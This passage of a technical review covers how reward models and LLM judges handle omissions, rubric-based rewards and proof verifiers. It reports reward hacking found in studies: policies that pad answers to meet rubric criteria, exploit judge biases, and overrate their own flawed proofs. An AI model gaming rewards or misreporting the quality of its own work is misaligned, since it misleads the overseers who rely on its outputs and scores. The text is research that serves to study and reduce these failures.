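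The researchers made 293 notes with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered, and paired each with an intact version. They then measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half. A reward model also has to score the worse of two texts lower. Eight versions of a judge built on a GPT model did this 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered content and 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. Guessing would give 50%. Asking explicitly about completeness made little difference to a judge that saw one note at a time. With a yes-or-no question, it flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the intact ones.

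Gaps that are easy to bridge can't explain that result. Fox and colleagues give the usual explanation, that omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text to check. They also cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty may be specific to language models.

Most of their judges ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made the task harder. Their best single prompt had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. With reasoning switched on, the judge using this prompt flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the perfect ones. This is an improvement, but the judge still missed most of the notes with omissions. The method also requires a transcript as a source of facts. For a rationale, the judge would have to work out what belongs on the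 list, unless someone had already written criteria for that question.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used the most capable judges in these studies, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored how comprehensive each step of a model's legal reasoning was. On average, their scores were close to those of human annotators or slightly lower, with no sign of the inflated scores in C2-Faith. But their rank correlations with the human scores were only 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33.

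Those correlations don't necessarily mean the judges were wrong. The three annotators were within a point of one another 87% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this low agreement to most ratings being nearly the same. When human scores vary so little, even a good judge's scores can't correlate strongly with them. Newer models may be less generous, but there isn't yet good evidence that they can rank texts by completeness.

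### Making training pairs by deletion

Deleted steps can also provide training data. A developer deletes a step from a complete solution and labels the original as better. The reward model then trains on these pairs with the usual loss, without the need for annotators. A 13-step solution with 8 middle steps yields 8 pairs from single deletions. If all 450 solutions in C2-Faith were that long, they would yield 3,600 pairs, more than half as many as Wu and colleagues obtained from 15 crowdworkers. Deleting several steps gives more comparisons, since a solution that lacks six steps should rank below one that lacks only one of those six.

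Unlike with human preferences, the developer also knows exactly why one text is better. If a program makes the shorter taxi rationale by deleting the sentence about the Pacific, the two rationales differ only in that sentence.

Researchers have trained models to find missing text for some time. *Narrative Incoherence Detection* (2020) sets the task of finding where a sentence is missing from a passage whose remaining sentences are each fluent on their own. *Mind the Gap* does something similar for math. It deletes one to three steps from each of several hundred thousand solutions, leaves about a fifth of the solutions unchanged, and trains a 7-billion-parameter model called CoT-Bridge to find the gaps and write the missing steps. On new solutions with the same kind of deletions, 78% of the gaps CoT-Bridge reported were real, and it found 78% of all the gaps. A prompted general model ten times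 the size scored about 34% on both measures.

CoT-Bridge repairs training data, but developers could turn it into a reward model by subtracting a point for each gap it finds. Its lead over the much larger model suggests that training on deletions can teach a model to look for omissions, at least of the kind it trained on.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a reward model on planted flaws and then used it to train policies. In their system, TraceLift, a policy writes reasoning and a second, fixed model uses it to produce an answer or a program. For each of 6,000 problems, they had a language model write flawed versions of a good piece of reasoning, with flaws such as conclusions without enough support, cases left out of a math solution and unusual inputs that a program failed to handle. Another language model scored every version against a rubric, and the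 reward model learned to predict those scores and to rank the original first.

If $q$ is the reward model's score and $u$ is how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate, the policy's reward is

$$0.5 \times \text{success} + 0.5 \times q \times u.$$

On programming tasks, a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B reached an average success rate of 54.9% with this reward, compared with 52.3% when the reward depended only on success. When the researchers removed $u$, so that the policy earned the quality score whether or not its reasoning helped, success fell to 51.6%. That is only slightly below 52.3%, but a reward model trained on planted flaws evidently didn't help on its own. According to the paper, reasoning can satisfy the rubric and still be too abstract or misleading for the second model to use.

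TraceLift is also only a partial test of completeness as a reward. Most of the planted flaws were wrong calculations, irrelevant filler or other errors, not omissions. In math, the instructions required each flawed version to lead to a wrong answer. The reward model could therefore learn to recognize bad math without being trained on any solution that was correct but had a step missing.

### Abrupt joins

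Deleting a step leaves signs besides the missing reason. The next step may begin with "this" when there is nothing for it to refer to, or use a number that hasn't come up before, and the text is shorter. A reward model that relied on these signs could rank most of its training pairs correctly without learning what a conclusion depends on.

GPT-3's taxi rationale has no abrupt joins. GPT-3 never wrote a sentence about the ocean, so none was deleted, and the two facts about Tokyo and New York fit together. A reward model that had learned to detect abrupt joins would probably give the rationale the highest score. A policy trained against it could then raise its score by writing smoother transitions, which would also make incomplete reasoning harder for people to notice.

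In *GRACE*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) trained a model to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. They found that making incorrect steps by editing correct ones didn't help, because the edited steps were too easy to spot and didn't resemble a language model's real mistakes. Instead, they sampled solutions with wrong answers from a language model and compared them with reference solutions.

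That produces more realistic errors, but the method wouldn't teach a model about omissions. A solution that skips a step and still gets the right answer never enters the data. When the comparison reveals a missing step in a wrong solution, the program adds the step and keeps looking for an error.

The results in *Mind the Gap* are more encouraging. The researchers used CoT-Bridge to fill gaps that already existed in math datasets, rather than gaps they had made by deleting steps. Training on the repaired version of the NuminaMath dataset raised one small model's average accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when the researchers inserted new steps at random places. CoT-Bridge must therefore have learned something about where solutions need more steps. However, the researchers measured whether the new steps helped another model learn, and a human reader might not have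 found the original solutions incomplete.

Developers could make the signs of deletion less useful by rewriting the text around each gap so that it reads naturally. But when Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, 44% of the attempts failed a check by a panel of models, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Developers should also check that each deletion removes something the reader needs, because otherwise they would train the reward model to demand obvious steps.

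Another option is to train a second model to plant errors that the reward model will miss, as in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025). The two models train against each other, and the planted errors become subtler over time. The reward model still missed some errors. The paper suggests this happened because the second model had trouble planting errors about a theorem's preconditions, the conditions that must hold for the theorem to apply. A solution that applies a theorem without checking its preconditions is missing a step, but it can read as smoothly as a complete one.

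## Can a checklist written for each question stand in for completeness?

A judge reading GPT-3's taxi rationale has to work out for itself that an ocean might belong there. Developers can do that work in advance by writing a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to one particular question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the text meets. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the text $y$ meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

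$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Someone might write this rubric for the taxi question:

| Criterion | Weight | Does GPT-3's rationale meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why no car could make the trip | 5 | No |
| Places the museum in New York | 2 | Yes |
| Gives a rough distance | 2 | Yes |
| Answers "no" | 2 | Yes |

GPT-3's rationale misses the key step but meets the three easy criteria, so it gets 6 of the 11 points, or 0.55. Adding a sentence about the Pacific would raise the reward to 1.

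With the first criterion, the judge can catch the omission by checking whether the text explains why a car couldn't get there, without having to work out whether anything is missing. Different lines of reasoning can also meet the criterion. A rationale that no road connects the two cities would get full marks, but not if it were scored on similarity to a reference about the ocean. Whoever writes the rubric decides what the intended reader needs, so a rubric for adults might give no points for mentioning the ocean.

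But whoever writes the rubric has to think of including the ocean. Without the first criterion, GPT-3's rationale would meet every other criterion and get a perfect score. Developers who use a rubric therefore still have to look for omissions, but in one list rather than in every text, and they can at least check that list before training starts.

### Training on checklists

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reward on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on its reference answer. The models labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Pitfall criteria are worded so that an answer earns the points by avoiding a mistake.

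These weights are fairly flat. Suppose a rubric has two Essential criteria, four Important ones, two Optional ones and two Pitfalls. An answer that fails one Essential criterion and meets all the others still scores 0.86.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question (16 here) and makes those that score above their average more likely. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of ten.

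Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative improvement over a policy trained on a judge's marks without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Using one generic list for every question, with criteria such as being concise and correct, worked less well because the list couldn't include what a particular question required.

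HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations, and physicians wrote the rubric for each one. It sorts the criteria along five axes, including completeness. Gunjal and colleagues used the physicians' rubrics to compare sources of criteria. They trained policies on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
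| Judge's mark, comparing the answer with a reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |

Having a model write a checklist first raised the score by 8 points, even without a reference answer. The model evidently has information about what makes a good answer that a judge doesn't use when it only gives a mark. Adding a reference answer raised the score another 4 points and made the model's checklists about as useful as the physicians'. The best checklists therefore still depended on someone having written a good answer to each question.

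HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics, so this comparison favors policies that have learned to satisfy rubrics. The gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, but it is much smaller.

### More complete answers, but worse ones

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions with machine-written rubrics. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare the model's answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

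Raters preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without seeing the rubric. The researchers repeated these ratings on HealthBench questions with the same trained model.

| Quality | Medical questions like those in training: before → after | HealthBench: before → after |
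|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The rubrics worked as a reward for completeness. Judges who hadn't seen them still found the answers more complete, at least in the sense that they covered more relevant topics. But the answers also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims. Wu and colleagues saw similar side effects when they removed their relevance reward.

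Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the rubrics. Criteria for including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X," carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but its score on the correctness and omission criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading, so this imbalance is likely wherever people or models write rubrics from a good answer.

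When the policy's answer to a given question met more of the inclusion criteria, it tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). Longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong, so the increase in false claims doesn't mean that each claim was more likely to be false.

The 78.4% figure also depends on what the judges were looking for. Judges without the rubric were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained policy's answers were much like the longer answer in that instruction. On HealthBench, where answers grew by only two-thirds, the reversal was weaker. Among questions with a clear winner under both methods, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model 68% of the time, while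 judges without it preferred the untrained model 57% of the time.

### Credit for things the text doesn't say

A policy can also earn undeserved points because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't. To separate these errors from gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubric and answers fixed and changed the judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and counted those that all three stronger judges rejected.

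With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share on medical questions rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% and then declined to 27.7%, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 31.6%. However, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B still lost 78.4% of the comparisons without a rubric, so the better judge reduced the first problem but did not remove the second.

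In 34.6% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the text didn't state the required content. Sometimes the judge had inferred a claim from context, and sometimes the claim was there but the required reason was missing. In another 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. So a judge may fill in a missing step even when the criterion specifies exactly what to look for.

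*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of someone with a stent who asks how often to see a doctor and whether that depends on where they live. One criterion required the model to ask for the person's location. The model said only that guidelines vary by location, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon then ran a deletion test on 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 removed everything that met the criterion, and the judge scored the answer again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements, these rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some deletions may have left enough for a reader to infer the missing content, but these results suggest that a rubric alone doesn't make a weak judge detect an omission.

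*MetaRubric* addresses this by asking for three scores per criterion, for whether the text satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether that content is supported. The credit is the lowest of the three. For the taxi rubric, a judge might give GPT-3's rationale 0.9 for satisfying the first criterion, since it seems obvious that no car could make the trip. If the judge also gave it 0 for containing an explanation, the credit would be 0.

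The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with an ordinary judge. It includes several other changes, such as a separate reward for facts that a small model can recover from the answer, so the rule about the lowest score accounts for only part of the gain. *MetaRubric* also rewords unclear criteria during training without changing their requirements. It therefore addresses the judge's errors but wouldn't add a missing ocean to the list.

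Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with medical experts on about 3,200 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing passes and failures. GPT-4o-mini scored 76, and GPT-OSS-120B and the three strongest judges scored 80 or 81, which the paper describes as within the range of agreement between people reported for HealthBench. These scores cover all kinds of criteria, not just completeness. Despite the small gap between 76 and 80, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits during training, because a policy learns to repeat the kinds of answers its judge wrongly credits.

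A single bias in a judge can be enough to cause reward hacking. In six of eight experiments in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced it by adding one known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise.

### Hiding some of the criteria

Another remedy is to make the judge's weaknesses harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hide a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored against the same shortened list, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look well organized, then raises the score only some of the time.

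GPT-4o-mini served as the judge during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was used to track quality. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model. HealthBench-Hard is a set of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and ResearchQA consists of questions about research topics.

| Test | Criteria hidden | Best score during training | Average late in training |
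|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and hiding 60% was slightly worse than hiding none. In an extended version, Yang and colleagues improved the results further by hiding similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate of a hidden criterion couldn't keep rewarding the same trick.

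The best scores are almost the same whether or not some of the criteria are hidden, so hiding them mainly slows the decline after the peak. On HealthBench-Hard, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better score than the late average with half the criteria hidden. But finding the peak requires a strong judge, which is expensive to run.

Hiding criteria may also work poorly for a rubric with one key step. The method adds noise to training without changing its average direction, and it adds the most for answers whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. If half of a long rubric is hidden at random, an answer that leads only because it mentions the ocean would lose credit for that 50% of the time, while an answer that leads on three easy criteria would lose all credit for them only about one time in eight. In the experiments, criteria about clinical content,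 which include completeness, still gained more than those about communication, so this drawback may not matter much in practice.

Because the rubric stays as its author wrote it, the method can't make up for a criterion that isn't there.

### When easy criteria make up for the key one

A reward of 0.55 is high for a taxi rationale that omits its most important step. A policy that can't work out that step can still learn to get the other six points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage from medical rubrics to this use of a weighted sum.

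The paper scores policies on HealthBench in two ways. The usual score is based on the criteria for each conversation. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, which cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. Ordinary rubric training of a 4-billion-parameter model raised the usual score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose text.

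The researchers also tested what changes the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming one more item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. So although the reward was based on a checklist, it barely penalized the most important omission.

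The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. For the taxi question, the first three criteria could form one group worth 9 points, and the answer "no" could form another worth 2. GPT-3's rationale would then earn 2/11, or 0.18. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, a condition (such as delaying urgent care) that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

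| Training | Appropriateness | Usual HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Giving one score for the whole list (Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation) did as well as ProRubric, as did a version with partial credit for each group. The all-or-nothing rule therefore doesn't seem essential, but removing the separate reward for each item helps.

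Strict groups can also remove the differences in reward that GRPO learns from. If every answer in a set fails the same groups, they all get the same reward. When the researchers merged the whole rubric into one group, this happened in about two-thirds of the sets.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the rubric scores are added up. Both explanations are probably right, since the best change to the adding-up recovered less than 40% of the loss and left appropriateness far below the untrained model's. A policy that only imitated example answers from the same dataset reached 66.3, although its accuracy on medical exam questions fell by almost 6 points.

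The results for science may be more relevant to rationales, because the criteria there often require deriving something rather than mentioning it. In 195 of 300 cases, naming an item left the reward unchanged. Appropriateness fell by 11 points in science, compared with 29 in medicine. Grouping the original criteria helped little, but ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points. A criterion such as "explains why no car could make the trip" is thus harder to satisfy just by naming something than "mentions an ocean".

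Grouping gives a key step more influence once it is on the list. It doesn't help find one that the author forgot.

### Finding what the list leaves out

Penalties can fill one kind of gap. Most rubrics list few things to avoid, so a policy can add false or irrelevant material without losing points. ProRubric's failure clauses are penalties of this kind, and they accounted for 2.3 points of appropriateness. An ordinary deduction would be weaker because a policy could earn the points back elsewhere. But a penalty for false claims or padding would not show that the taxi rubric should have mentioned an ocean.

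Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and command-line tasks. They had GPT-5.5 play five specialists who voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare the votes with the rubric's weights, criteria voted more essential tended to carry less weight. On average, an answer could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion and still keep 95% of its score. Some of the disagreement between votes and weights may come from GPT-5.5's errors rather than the experts'.

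The researchers then deliberately damaged the rubrics. The panel voted on how essential each criterion was, and its average vote held steady when the researchers deleted half the criteria, because it could vote only on those that remained. A missing criterion is hard to detect for the same reason as a missing step. A simple classifier could identify the type of damage 75% of the time from 17 measurements, but it worked by comparing each damaged rubric with the intact original, which a developer with a new rubric doesn't have.

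Sample answers can provide some of the missing information. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, give a model eight answers to the question and have it propose criteria. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into more specific ones. The method then discards criteria that overlap with others or that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, and repeats the process until it finds few new criteria.

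They tested the resulting rubrics on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric. With a rubric it wrote from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, so a poor list can be worse than none. Seeing sample answers before writing the list raised accuracy to 66.8%, and the full method reached 73.3%. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The longer lists helped GPT-4o tell better answers from worse ones, which isn't quite the same as being complete.

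Developers can also update the rubric as the policy changes. In *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes eight video scripts for each request. When all eight get full marks on a criterion, that criterion no longer affects training, so GPT-5.4 replaces it with one based on remaining differences between the scripts and leaves the other criteria unchanged.

One replacement criterion comes close to testing for a missing step. Eight scripts for a ghost story all contained the requested elements. The new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full marks, while another got zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

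On a 100-point scale, policies trained with fixed rubrics averaged 71.98. Replacing criteria with ones about desired qualities raised the average to 73.96, and using ones about observed flaws raised it to 75.80. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the results, but people also tended to prefer the flaw-based policy's scripts. In 60 comparisons, majorities chose its script 38 times and the fixed-rubric policy's 13 times. But two other updating methods, which changed criteria more freely, did worse than fixed rubrics.

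Both *RARE* and Shen and colleagues' method can add criteria that the original author missed, which the remedies for judge errors can't do. But both rely on differences between answers, so they are unlikely to find a step that every answer omits. If eight taxi rationales all leave out the ocean, comparing them won't reveal the omission. This is less of a problem for Shen and colleagues' method because its samples come from two strong models, whereas *RARE* compares only the policy's own scripts.

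A different approach is to accept that the list will be incomplete and add a second score that doesn't depend on it. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine the rubric score $s_r$ with a judge's mark for the answer as a whole, $s_g$. For questions without requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, the reward is

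$$R = \frac{s_r + \alpha s_g}{1 + \alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the overall mark. Suppose the taxi rubric has no criterion for the ocean, so that GPT-3's rationale gets a rubric score of 1. If the judge gives it 6 out of 10 overall and $\alpha = 1$, the reward is 0.8, which leaves room for a better rationale to score higher.

Policies trained with the combined reward improved by 5 to 9 points on average across tests of writing, following instructions and answering difficult user requests. Weng and colleagues gradually reduced $\alpha$, the weight on the overall mark, during training. The overall mark therefore mattered least at the end, when a policy has had the most time to learn what the rubric leaves out. Even at full weight, the overall mark can penalize an omission the rubric doesn't list only if the judge detects it unprompted.

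## What does training on proofs show?

In mathematics, developers have trained judges to find omissions that no checklist mentions, and have then used those judges as rewards. A proof must contain all the reasoning that leads to its conclusion, so a complete proof is one with full coverage. Consider a proof that $\sqrt2$ isn't a fraction. Assume that $\sqrt2 = p/q$, where $p$ and $q$ are whole numbers with no common factor. Then $p^2 = 2q^2$, so $p$ is even. But $q$ is even too, which contradicts the assumption. All of this is correct, but the proof doesn't explain why $q$ is even. (Since $p$ is even, $p^2$ is divisible by 4, so $q^2$ is even.)

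### Learning to score a proof

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used a reward that covers this kind of gap to train a model to write proofs. Developers had mostly trained models on mathematics by rewarding the right final answer. That gives full marks to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it doesn't work for a problem that asks only for a proof.

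The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had an existing model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs.

| Score | What the proof is like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step clearly justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall, but with minor errors or omitted details |
| 0 | Fatally flawed, or missing something critical |

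The proof about $\sqrt2$ and a complete proof with a small arithmetic error would probably both get 0.5, because the scale doesn't separate completeness from correctness.

Next, they trained a verifier, a generative reward model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any problems with the proof and predicts the experts' score. It sees no reference solution. If the experts gave the proof $s$ and the verifier predicts $s'$, its reward is

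$$R = F \times (1 - |s' - s|),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise.

This reward doesn't penalize invented criticisms when the predicted score is right. For example, the verifier gets full reward if it wrongly marks $p^2 = 2q^2$ in the $\sqrt2$ proof as a miscalculation but predicts the correct score of 0.5.

### Checking the criticisms

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's analysis. Experts scored a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1 according to whether the problems they listed were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. Its score $m$ then became another factor in the verifier's reward:

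$$R = F \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times m.$$

Here is what the verifier could earn for the $\sqrt2$ proof if the experts gave it 0.5 and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| What the verifier reports | Predicted score | Reward without the check | $m$ | Reward with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given for $q$ being even | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An invented miscalculation | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
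| Both of these | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No problems | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the verifier misses the gap, but $m$ is still 1 because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that finds nothing wrong, even if the proof has obvious errors. The check therefore penalizes invented problems but not missed ones, so the verifier learns to find omissions only from the experts' score.

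The check could even make the verifier less likely to report gaps. Suppose the verifier assigns probability $g$ to a proof having a gap worth half a mark, and the proof is otherwise perfect. Without the check, the expected reward is $(1+g)/2$ for reporting the gap and $1 - g/2$ for reporting nothing, so reporting the gap is better whenever $g$ is above 1/2. With the check, a false report earns nothing, so the expected reward for reporting the gap falls to $g$ and the threshold rises to 2/3.

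Shao and colleagues found that the verifier predicted scores for new proofs as accurately as before, so any such effect was probably small. The average quality of its analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the meta-verifier had also helped train the verifier, these scores are weaker evidence than expert ratings would be. If they are accurate, the verifier's criticisms became more trustworthy, but there is no sign that it found more of the gaps.

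### Training the proof writer

The policy in this system is a model that writes proofs, and its basic reward is the verifier's score. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both:

$$R = F \times \bigl[\,0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\, m\,\bigr].$$

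Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the policy gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of the criticisms in the self-assessment.

If the policy submits the $\sqrt2$ proof and the verifier gives it 0.5, the reward is $0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62$ when the policy admits the gap and $0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50$ when it calls the proof perfect. Honesty about the gap therefore raises the reward, but filling the gap and then calling the proof perfect raises it further, to 1.

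This reward also discourages the early stopping seen in the Venus rationale and the padding seen with rubrics. A proof that stops early loses marks. A complete proof already gets the top score of 1, so extra sentences can't raise its score and could introduce mistakes.

### Labels without experts

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labeling:

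1. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of those checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed problem, the label is 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

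In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts completely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

The fourth step treats a proof as complete if no analysis found a gap. That is reasonable if the verifier detects each gap at least occasionally. With a 10% chance of detecting it each time, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about once in 850 proofs. But the verifier may fill in a missing step from its own knowledge every time it reads the proof, and then more analyses won't help. The proof would get a label of 1, and the next verifier would be trained to accept such gaps.

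### Who graded the results?

The reported results come from two kinds of grader, human experts and the system's own models.

| Result | Graded by |
|---|---|
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate competition: 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025: 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024: 4 of 6 solved, part marks on another | Experts |
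| IMO-ProofBench, 30 basic problems: better than Google DeepMind's olympiad system | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems: better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own verifier |
| 31 problems proposed for IMO 2024: proofs improve as the model revises them | Its own verifier |

The expert grades are the main reason to take the method seriously. Experts judged 11 of the model's 12 Putnam 2024 proofs complete and found only minor errors in the other. The best human score on that exam was 90.

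These proofs also came from an intensive search for high scores. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. The fully solved problems were the ones whose proofs passed every check, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. If the verifier had an easily exploited weakness, so much selection should have exposed it, and the experts would have seen convincing but incomplete proofs. The policies in Wen and colleagues' study did become better at defending wrong answers.

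The Putnam and Chinese problems were about a year old when the paper came out, so their solutions may have been in the training data. This is less of a concern for the IMO problems, which were only a few months old. Also, a single score covers both errors and omissions, so the results don't show how much better the model became at including every step.

### Cheaper labels for verifiers

Since then, much of the research on proof verifiers has been about getting good labels with less expert time. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three language models give a total of five verdicts on each proof, and kept only proofs on which all five agreed. They sorted the proofs into batches by problem source, writing method and model, had people check a sample from each batch, and threw out any batch where the people disagreed with the models too often. Of 30 batches, 18 passed, with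 an average agreement of 94.3%. The final set has 20,904 examples. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more to label everything by hand.

One of their methods for writing flawed proofs was to hide key steps of a correct proof and ask a model to fill them in. This improves on deleting steps. The resulting proof reads smoothly but often contains an unjustified jump. About 72% of the examples they kept from this method were incorrect.

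The largest ProofVerifier model, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of 238 test proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. The test also measures how well models catch missing reasoning, which few tests do. Of the 97 incorrect proofs, 57% had what the researchers call incomplete logic flow. The 8-billion-parameter version rejected 42.7% of these before training and 56.8% afterward, so it still accepted more than four in ten.

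### Accepting a proof only if every check does

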